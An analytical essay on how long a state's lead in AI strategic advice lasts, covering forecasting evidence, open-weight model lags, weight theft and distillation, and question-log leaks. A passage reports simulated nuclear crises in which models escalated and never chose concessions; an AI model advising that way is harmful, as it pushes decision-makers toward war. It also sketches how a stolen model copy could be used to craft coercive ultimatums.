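# How quickly superior strategic AI spreads to rival states

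## What a lead in strategic AI consists of

Governments have begun to take advice from artificial intelligence on foreign policy and war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Claude, a commercial AI model, through a military software platform made by Palantir during the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. A state that gets better advice than its rivals has an advantage until they get something comparable. How long that takes depends on what the rivals have to obtain and how they can obtain it.

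An *advisory system* is everything a state uses to get strategic advice from AI: the model, its tools and instructions, the state's own data, and the people who question the model and check its answers. The *leader* is the state with the better advisory system, and the *rival* is the state trying to match it.

### What strategic advice covers and how good it is

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) breaks foreign-policy work into tasks that an AI system could do. It could identify what each party to a dispute wants and what constrains it, look for signs that a crisis is about to escalate, and list policy options with their trade-offs. It could also check draft agreements for obligations and ambiguities, and track whether the other side is complying with an agreement. Most of these tasks depend on forecasting, inferring an opponent's intentions, and planning negotiations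 or campaigns.

Forecasting is the best-measured part of strategic AI. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary commercial model inside a program that makes it search for sources, split the question into parts and combine the results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes one that took five minutes and $8 to produce a probability for a public health question, citing 212 sources. In the same month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, and the forecasting firm Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that matching a fixed baseline is not the same as competing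 against live forecasters. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

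On ordinary questions (will these two countries be at war within a year?), the best AI forecasts about as well as the best people. But leaders mostly need to know what will happen *if they take a particular action*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at such conditional questions, and that experts there still rated it below top superforecasters in November 2026. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. States tend to impose sanctions when relations are already bad, so war can be more likely after sanctions even if sanctions don't cause it. Alexander describes researchers testing whether AI can tell correlation from causation by having it forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision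 and watch what follows.

The evidence on reading an opponent is more mixed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model had to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own. The options ranged from surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, and it won every game. Under deadlines, the same skill failed badly. In one game, Claude was close to victory and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which is a worrying habit in an adviser. Newer models have since replaced all three, so their exact scores matter less than the pattern.

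AI planning looks strongest on narrow problems. Nellis Air Force Base reported that in a US Air Force experiment, the best AI tools produced attack plans in under a minute, and 97% of the plans were viable. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in an earlier round, AI made plans about 400 times faster than people did, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. These plans concern fuel, routes and timing, which are very different problems from deciding whether to fight. There is very little public evidence on diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers and found 12 that evaluate AI on statecraft, seven of which use stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Governments may have secret tests, but the public case that AI gives good strategic advice rests mainly on forecasting, with a fair amount of extrapolation.

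### Weights, and who may use them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. A rival would most like to copy the file that stores them. In *training*, the developer runs huge quantities of text and practice problems through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, takes a great deal of computing power and money. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers. It also needs specialised chips, but one answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training did. Anyone who has the weights can go straight to inference, so copying a model can be much quicker than building one.

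Developers differ in how much access they give others to their models. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines without further contact with the developer. One of the largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. With a commercially sold model, customers send questions and get answers, but the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. The seller can record the questions, refuse some of them, or cut a customer off. A *withheld model* is not sold to the public. Its developer uses it internally or shares it with chosen parties, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. A state could in principle have a withheld model that nobody outside has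 heard of.

### Points, months and lead duration

A trailing model's *lag* is how many months earlier the best models reached the level it reaches now. Suppose there is a test of strategic skill on which the leader's best model scores 150 and the rival's best scores 142. The rival is eight points behind. If the leader has been gaining two points a month, its best model scored 142 four months ago, so the rival's lag is four months.

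Now let progress double to four points a month, with the rival still following the same path four months later. Once the faster pace has lasted four months, the rival trails by 16 points. Its lag has not changed at all, and a headline that put it "still four months behind" would be correct, yet the difference in the quality of advice (as far as the test captures it) is twice what it was. The reverse also holds. If the rival somehow kept the gap to eight points at the faster pace, its lag would fall to two months. At a steady pace the rule is simply

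gap in points = leader's points per month × lag in months.

On real indexes, too, the same lead in months can mean a larger or smaller gap in capability, depending on the rate of progress. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that puts models and tests on a single scale. Each test gets a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a number for how sharply scores rise around that level. Each model gets the capability score that best predicts all its results. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving by about 25 points a year in July 2026 and OpenAI's by 14.3. At those rates, a four-month lag is a little over eight points on Anthropic's trend and a little under five on OpenAI's. It is unclear how large a gap in points would make one side's diplomats do noticeably better.

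The measure that matters to a state is *lead duration*, the time from the leader's first use of a capability to a rival's first use of a comparable one. For a capability the rival does not yet have, lead duration has to be forecast, whereas a lag measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. The two can differ a lot. If the rival in the example gains only one point a month, it needs eight months to get from 142 to 150, although its lag today is four months. Similarly, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag at about five months, but projected from the national trend that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview. Because lead duration is counted from first use, it does not begin while a model sits unused in a laboratory.

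A rival whose AI adviser is comparable in ability to the leader's may still get different advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested several models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. The models made different choices, and in escalation scenarios, how often they chose nuclear threats or nuclear use depended on which state they were advising.

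### Three clocks

It helps to time three things separately:

- The *exclusivity clock* measures how long the leader alone has the capability. When it stops, the lead is over.
- The *secrecy clock* measures how long the rival does not know that the capability exists.
- The *copying clock* measures how long the rival needs to match the capability once it knows.

Suppose the leader's negotiators start using a new AI adviser in January. The rival finds out in June and has a comparable one the following March. The leader keeps the adviser secret for five months, the rival takes another nine to copy it, and the leader therefore has exclusive use of that capability for 14 months.

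The sum works only because this rival did nothing until June. A rival with its own research programme might have reached the same level in April without knowing what the leader had, which would have ended the leader's exclusive hold after three months even though its secret was still safe. Another rival may know everything on the first day and still need years to catch up because it lacks chips. Different measures also affect different delays, since guarding the weights slows copying and saying nothing about the model keeps the rival unaware of it for longer.

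Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long a commercial developer can keep a model secret. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April. A rival that relied on official announcements would have learned of it six weeks after those employees got access. A rival that knows a model exists may still not know whether a government has begun to take advice from it, or on what subjects.

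### How a rival catches up

A rival can stop the exclusivity clock by any of these routes, or by several at once:

- **Its own research.** The rival trains a comparable model itself, which is easier than going first because the leader's results show which directions pay off.
- **Open-weight release.** A developer publishes the weights of a good enough model, and the rival downloads them.
- **Commercial access.** The rival buys answers from the same model the leader uses, or from a close competitor of it, openly or through intermediaries.
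- **Distillation.** The rival collects a stronger model's outputs and trains its own model on them.
- **Theft of weights.** Spies or hackers take the file itself, and the rival runs it.
- **Theft or leakage of *algorithmic insights*.** The rival learns the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train, for instance from a recruited employee, and applies them in its own training.

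Each of these gives a rival a capable model but not the rest of an advisory system, such as the leading state's files on its opponents or staff who know when to doubt the model's answers.

### Whether leaders listen

A better model gives a state a lead in strategy only if its leaders act differently because of it, and good advice does not automatically change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after a discussion with an AI chatbot, after a discussion with another person, or with no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations were the same in all the groups. The result applies only loosely to cabinet decisions, which are neither small nor private, but it shows that people can think highly of an adviser without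 acting on the advice. Astral Codex Ten's essay gives a related reason for pessimism about governments. They already pursue policies that hardly any expert supports, and it is hard to see why an AI expert would stop them.

Speed of adoption may matter more than the quality of the model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that to turn AI into national power, a country needs to deploy good-enough systems quickly and widely, and have organisations that can adapt to them. If Horowitz is right, a government that consults a months-old model every day could be better advised than one that owns the best model but rarely uses it.

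## Which parts of a state's AI advisory system can be copied

A rival could copy some parts of an advisory system more easily than the model itself, but it could hardly copy others at all.

Most of the public evidence on what these systems contain comes from the US military. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had chosen Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning system for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Scale AI provides the *agents*, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Microsoft provides the language models, and the arms company Anduril provides a software platform. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, each agent acts as a digital staff officer, and the finished system will search internal databases and run military simulations.

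The secrets needed to answer a question are usually stored outside the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a walled-off library of classified reports that this analyst has clearance to read, then passes what it finds to a commercial model on secure servers, and the model writes an answer. Many such systems delete the question and the answer when the session ends. The model learns nothing from the exchange, and an analyst who works on Iraq can't use it to read files about China.

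The table covers each part of such a system. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Component | Can a rival take it? | How might the owner find out? | How fast does a copy lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, as a very large file | Unusual traffic from the servers; possibly never | Over months, as better models appear |
| Algorithmic insights | Yes, sometimes in one conversation | Rarely; a rival's sudden progress is a weak clue | Weeks to years |
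| Fine-tuning data and training environments | Yes, from the state or its contractors | Records of who opened the files | Over years |
| Instructions and tool software | Yes, or the rival can write its own | Records of who opened the files | Over months |
| Classified data and live feeds | Stored files, but not the sources behind them | The rival acts on the contents | Days for ship positions, decades for informants' names |
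| Staff and routines | Only piecemeal, by recruiting people | People leave | Slowly, but much of the value never transfers |
| Question log | Yes, if the owner keeps one | The rival seems oddly well prepared | Days or months for plans, longer for habits |

### From weights to routines

The model's weights are probably the most valuable single thing to steal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that a thief can use and adapt the model immediately, without further research. The owner can keep the file on a few guarded servers, but copying it leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never learn of the theft, as SecurityWeek notes. The developer may also guard the weights. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service for classified work, in which the company runs the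 safety software and its own cleared engineers help the government. A rival might find it easier to steal from the developer than from the Pentagon. However, a stolen copy doesn't include any improvements or new models the owner develops after the theft.

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and experts at the RAND workshop thought that even some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call. A rival needs chips, data and engineers to turn an insight into a model that can give advice, but it can then use the insight in every model it trains. The advantage from an insight can last anywhere from weeks to years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that such insights together halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that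 rate, a developer who missed two years of progress would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. In practice nobody misses all of it, because researchers publish many of their methods.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which for an advisory system might be past crises with experts' assessments. A *training environment* is a simulated task, such as a wargame, in which a model practises and gets a score. Some of this material may leave the government. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts from July 2025 under which four AI companies may receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would help the companies refine their models. The Air Force's WarMatrix wargaming system could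 presumably also serve as a training environment. Air Combat Command describes it as joining existing military models and data with AI. A rival that stole such exercises could train one model after another on them until the weapons and doctrines in them were out of date. It could also learn from them which answers the owner considers good.

Instructions and tool software are text and ordinary code, so a rival that can't steal them can write its own. They greatly affect how useful a model is. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The models differ too, but the official blamed the tools, because the Pentagon's platform offered no way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate,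 but a rival that stole an excellent model and used it only through a basic chat window would probably lose much of the benefit.

A thief can copy stored classified reports but not the satellites, intercepts and informants that will produce the next ones. Storing the reports in separate collections limits the damage, since one analyst's account opens only that analyst's files. Some stolen information, such as a count of warships, may be out of date within days, but an informant's name stays useful to a rival for as long as the informant is alive. The state that held the names may discover their theft only when the rival starts making arrests.

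Staff and routines are the hardest part to copy. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's journal, says analysts' core work includes weighing competing interpretations, judging how confident to be and bringing disagreement into the open. A rival can recruit someone who does this well, but the habit of arguing belongs to a whole office. So do small rules, such as one official's requirement, described to Vincent, that staff run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. However, this component may be shrinking. As a state hands more of this work to the model, a rival that steals the model file gets more of the advisory system. The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that the agency's planned AI assistants would not do analysts' thinking for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026), but the agency had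 recently produced its first intelligence report without human involvement (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026).

### A stolen model without the owner's secrets

Suppose a rival steals the model that answered the warship question but not the library of reports. Asked the same question, the copy can use only public information, which may be months old, and it might confidently give a wrong number. Its advice on whether the fleet could hold off an attack would then rely on that number. The copy reasons just as well as the original, but its advice on the owner's problems is different and usually worse.

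A rival that copies the model mostly wants advice on its own problems, such as what its own ships should do. For that it has its own reports and informants, and it knows its own intentions better than any foreign power does. With access to this information, the copy could be about as useful to the rival as the original is to its owner. Connecting the model to a government's files takes work. German describes a company that cleans up messy files for businesses and the government, including obscure classified formats, so that a model can search them. Some rivals have already started using AI in government. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, lists documented Chinese state uses of the domestic models DeepSeek and Qwen. A government that has learned to work with one model should find it easier to switch to a better one.

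If the owner trains a model on secrets, a copy of the ordinary commercial version becomes a poorer substitute for it. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon plans to let companies train models on classified data, which until now models could read but not learn from. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that these would be separate versions for military use. A model trained this way could draw on past operations that never became public. But anyone who stole it could also get some of the classified files, because the right questions can make a model reveal documents from its training. Former CIA analyst Emily Harding said, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but a model trained on too little of this data can't do its job.

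### Predicting the owner's advice

A rival that steals a state's AI adviser can ask it the questions that the state's officials are probably asking and read the answers. The rival can therefore learn much more about when the state will fire its missiles than it could from a stolen missile design, which reveals little about timing.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) analyses a civilian version of this problem, in which an adviser's client may also consult an AI. A human expert's advice may rest on private information, but the adviser can often roughly reproduce a widely available AI's advice by asking the same tool, and so allow for it beforehand. A hostile state with a copy of a rival's advisory system could predict the rival's advice in the same way. It could also write 50 versions of an ultimatum, repeatedly ask the copy how the rival should respond to each, and send the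 version for which the copy most often recommended giving way.

Watching the owner's behaviour from outside is a much weaker method. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that two AI systems can behave identically in every situation observed so far and still choose differently in a new one. For example, an adviser that has always recommended a higher alert when a neighbour holds military exercises may treat exercises as dangerous in themselves, or only as a sign of bad relations. If a treaty then fixes the dates of all exercises in advance, the first kind of adviser still recommends the alert and the second does not. An outside observer can sometimes rule out some decisions, but can narrow them to one only under special conditions. A rival that has the model can describe the new situation to it and see what it recommends.

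It helps a rival to have the same model as the owner. Payne found large differences between models in simulated nuclear crises, and *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that each model had its own pattern of risk-taking. In military scenarios they all tended to accept more risk when they seemed to be losing, especially two versions of Claude 4. But even a different model gives a rival some information. *The Prompt War* (2025) tested several models on military interventions and found that public support and the chance of victory usually mattered far more than humanitarian, economic or military costs, whichever model gave the advice. The models' average willingness to intervene varied a lot, however. A rival using a different model might therefore guess what would push the owner towards force, but not how close the owner was to using it. All these models are now old, and it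 is unclear whether newer ones differ as much.

Private data is the owner's best protection against a rival that has copied its model. If an intercepted message shows that the rival is bluffing, the owner's model may recommend standing firm while the rival's copy, which lacks the message, predicts that it will recommend a concession. The copy's predictions therefore fail when the owner's secrets matter most to the decision. Keeping the model's instructions private also helps. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a crisis simulation in which models' choices varied with the country they represented, so a rival that guesses the owner's instructions wrongly may also guess the advice wrongly.

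Randomness in a model's answers gives its owner only limited protection against a rival with a copy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a crisis or ran it again. Suppose a model recommends sanctions in 70% of runs and talks in the other 30%. A rival who knows the owner's question can run the copy a few hundred times to estimate these odds, then guess sanctions and be right about any single answer 70% of the time. If the owner runs the model 25 times and follows the majority to get steadier advice, the majority will favour sanctions about 98% of the time, so the rival's guess will almost always be right.

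If a state fine-tunes or replaces its model, an earlier copy can become useless for predicting the advice that state receives, even though the copy still gives good advice. Vincent reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and that the work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved months earlier. A copy of Claude stolen that January would still have given a rival good advice in the autumn, but it would have been unreliable for predicting the advice American officers were getting on Maven.

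A rival may also not know which model an official is using. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to a platform that already offered Google's Gemini. The military version of a model can also differ from the public one. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document requesting a version with "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final contract leaves it out. These differences protect the owner only on questions where the models disagree, because if every good model gives the same answer, the rival doesn't need to steal the one the official uses.

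### What a question log gives away

A stolen log shows a rival what the owner's officials are asking, which the rival would still have to guess if it had only copied the model. If planners have asked forty times in a week how long a particular island could survive a blockade, the rival learns something important even without seeing the answers.

The logs can be very large. The Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.3 million users who wrote tens of millions of prompts in its first five months (DefenseScoop, 2026). By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026). German described the platform in April as open only to unclassified work, so its log should contain no war plans. But patterns in routine questions could still reveal sensitive information. For example, a sudden rise in questions about cold-weather fuel from units that normally work in the desert could reveal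 a deployment before anyone announces it. Tens of millions of prompts were once too many to read, but a rival can now use its own AI to read them.

Logs can also mislead, because staff study options that their leaders will never choose, and a military that plans for every contingency will ask the system about all of them. A state that suspected a leak could add false questions, though these might confuse its own staff. A log of plans loses most of its value once the plans are carried out or dropped, but old entries still show which officials rely on AI and what they often forget to ask.

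A log is especially useful to a rival that also has the model. It contains the exact wording of the questions, and also the private data if it includes the passages the system retrieved from classified libraries. The rival can then replay the owner's consultations almost exactly, and vary them to see what would have changed the advice. Randomness and later fine-tuning don't hide the questions, because the rival has already read them in the log.

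Deleting questions and answers after each session works much better, but it also destroys the record needed to find out why a piece of advice turned out badly. Other software can also still examine a request before it is deleted. OpenAI says it will run its own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to verify that the Pentagon's uses stay within agreed limits. Even if those classifiers store nothing, they give a spy another place to read the questions.

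## Open-weight models and how far they trail

The simplest way for a rival state to get a better AI adviser is to wait until somebody publishes one. The state needs chips to run the model, but it doesn't need spies or its own AI industry, and nobody can cut off its access afterwards. The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay with their developers. As long as developers keep publishing open-weight models, that lag sets a rough upper limit on how long any advantage from the model alone can last. Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about ten.

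### How to compute a lag

To compute a lag, a researcher combines each model's results on many tests into one score, finds the date when a closed model first reached the open model's score, and counts the days from then until the open model's release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337. The first closed model on sale to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

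By 3 December the lag for the same pair was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when somebody releases a stronger open model. The 64-day figure is more useful because it measures how long anyone who relied on open weights had to wait for a model as capable as Fable 5.1. By 3 December Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and no open model had matched it.

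Raschka looked for the first model to reach a given score. The alternative is to draw a smooth line through the scores of the best closed models and see when it reached the open model's score. The two methods can give very different lags. Suppose the best closed model scored 300 in January, its successor scored 340 in July, and an open model scored 320 in October. The first closed model to reach 320 was the July one, so Raschka's method gives a lag of three months. A straight line from 300 to 340 passes 320 in April, which makes the lag six months. The first method better reflects what a government could have bought, since nobody was selling a 320-point model in April. The second depends less on release dates and may be closer to what developers had in their laboratories.

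The estimated lag also depends on how researchers handle uncertainty in the scores. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI refitted its capability index many times on randomly resampled test results. It treated an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it calculated how long ago the best closed model had last been level with the best open one by this standard. The average was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

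### What the measurements found

Several organisations now publish estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and fits trend lines to the results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Chinese company. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, looks for the closed models closest to a given open model in hacking performance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking skills.

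| Source | Trailing models | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's index, averaged | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index, averaged | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models against American ones | Epoch's index, averaged | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
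| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Trend line, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Most similar US model | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Most similar closed model, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models | Trend in task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
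| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | First closed model with the same score | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

Epoch's US–China figure is larger than its open–closed figures, probably in part because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in the early years. Chinese open models are now ahead of American ones. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than China's Kimi.

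It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests open models have since narrowed the gap. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how unreliable such projections are. The lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been falling since mid-2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin also warned that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On the projected date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.

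Each month of lag also came to mean a larger gap in ability during 2026. In the spring, the average gap on Epoch's index was eight points, or four months. Fable 5.1 scored 166 on that index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so Anthropic's models gained eight points in about ten weeks. At that pace, a rival two months behind in late 2026 would trail by nearly as many points as a rival four months behind did in the spring.

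Estimates of how far a single model trails can vary widely, as they did for Kimi K3. When its weights came out in July 2026, Raschka's method put it 95 days behind, while scaling01 estimated about five months. The British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking skill and found it well below the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a test of building working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes called these results preliminary and didn't convert them into months. Still, a government that looked only at the general index would have thought Kimi K3 much closer to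 the frontier than one that looked at the hacking results.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests. Anyone can read the questions in a public test, so they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its own figures may understate the lag.

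DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on familiar public tests, scoring 90% to Opus's 91% on graduate-level science questions and 96% to its 95% on a mathematics contest. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs from one language to another, and 46% to 63% on a largely private set of abstract puzzles.

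Tuning does not explain all of this. The mathematics contest can hardly show a gap, because every model CAISI tested scored at least 93%. One of the widest gaps was on a *public* set of hard hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Private tests tend to be newer and harder, so some of the extra lag on them may come from difficulty rather than secrecy. Private testing can also exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoids this problem by running the downloaded weights on servers it controls.

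The measured gap depends almost as much on which skills are tested. In CAISI's late-2025 tests, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on one mathematics test, but it solved 40% of the problems on the hacking test Cybench, compared with GPT-5's 74%. Longer tasks also seem to widen the gap. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven months behind in the simulated network attack, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps in order. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it can't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar lag of about seven months on a test of a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Advising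 on a crisis is also a long task with many parts, so the longer lags are probably a better guide to it.

Most of the people who publish these numbers have an interest in what they show. Companies that give away their models want customers to believe they are nearly as good as the expensive ones. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Companies that sell closed models want customers to believe the gap is large, although they may want lawmakers to think open models are dangerously good.

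Nearly all the estimates compare open models only with closed models that are on sale. Epoch and Raschka point out that developers may have better ones in private, but CAISI tested one such withheld model, Mythos Preview, alongside GLM-5.2. Although Mythos Preview had been announced two months earlier, it scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. A state whose advisers had Mythos Preview would have been much further ahead of the open models than the usual figures imply.

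Even so, other models may soon match a particular skill of a withheld model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks by itself. Only about five months earlier, Anthropic, where they work, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. The two models may not be equally good at it.

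### Objections to CAISI's eight months

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the highest for any recent model, and it comes from a government with a stake in the answer, so it deserves a closer look. CAISI scores models with a version of *item response theory*, a method from exam statistics that, like Epoch's index, estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

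chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty)).

CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question whether this kind of statistics suits AI, because AI test results often look unlike the human exam results it was designed for. CAISI had only 35 models, while an exam board may have many thousands of candidates. CAISI answers that it chose the simplest version of the method, which also predicted results well. The objection applies to Epoch's index too, so it can't explain why CAISI's estimate of the lag is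 twice as long as Epoch's.

The choice of tests probably explains more. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subjects. Two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both, so two of the nine tests it took account for roughly two-fifths of the result. CAISI replies that it committed to its tests before it saw any scores. That rules out picking tests to make DeepSeek look bad, but another sensible set of subjects could still have given a shorter lag. More generally, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can fairly compare models from different years. CAISI partly solves this by including older tests that link the older models to the newer ones.

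CAISI's procedures make crude bias unlikely, even though NIST, the standards agency to which it belongs, says the centre is supposed to help "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that the model was running properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used wording supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five tests out of seven. Its estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in hacking, about four months, agrees with UK AISI's on short exercises. The two institutes work together, so this is useful support but not a fully independent check.

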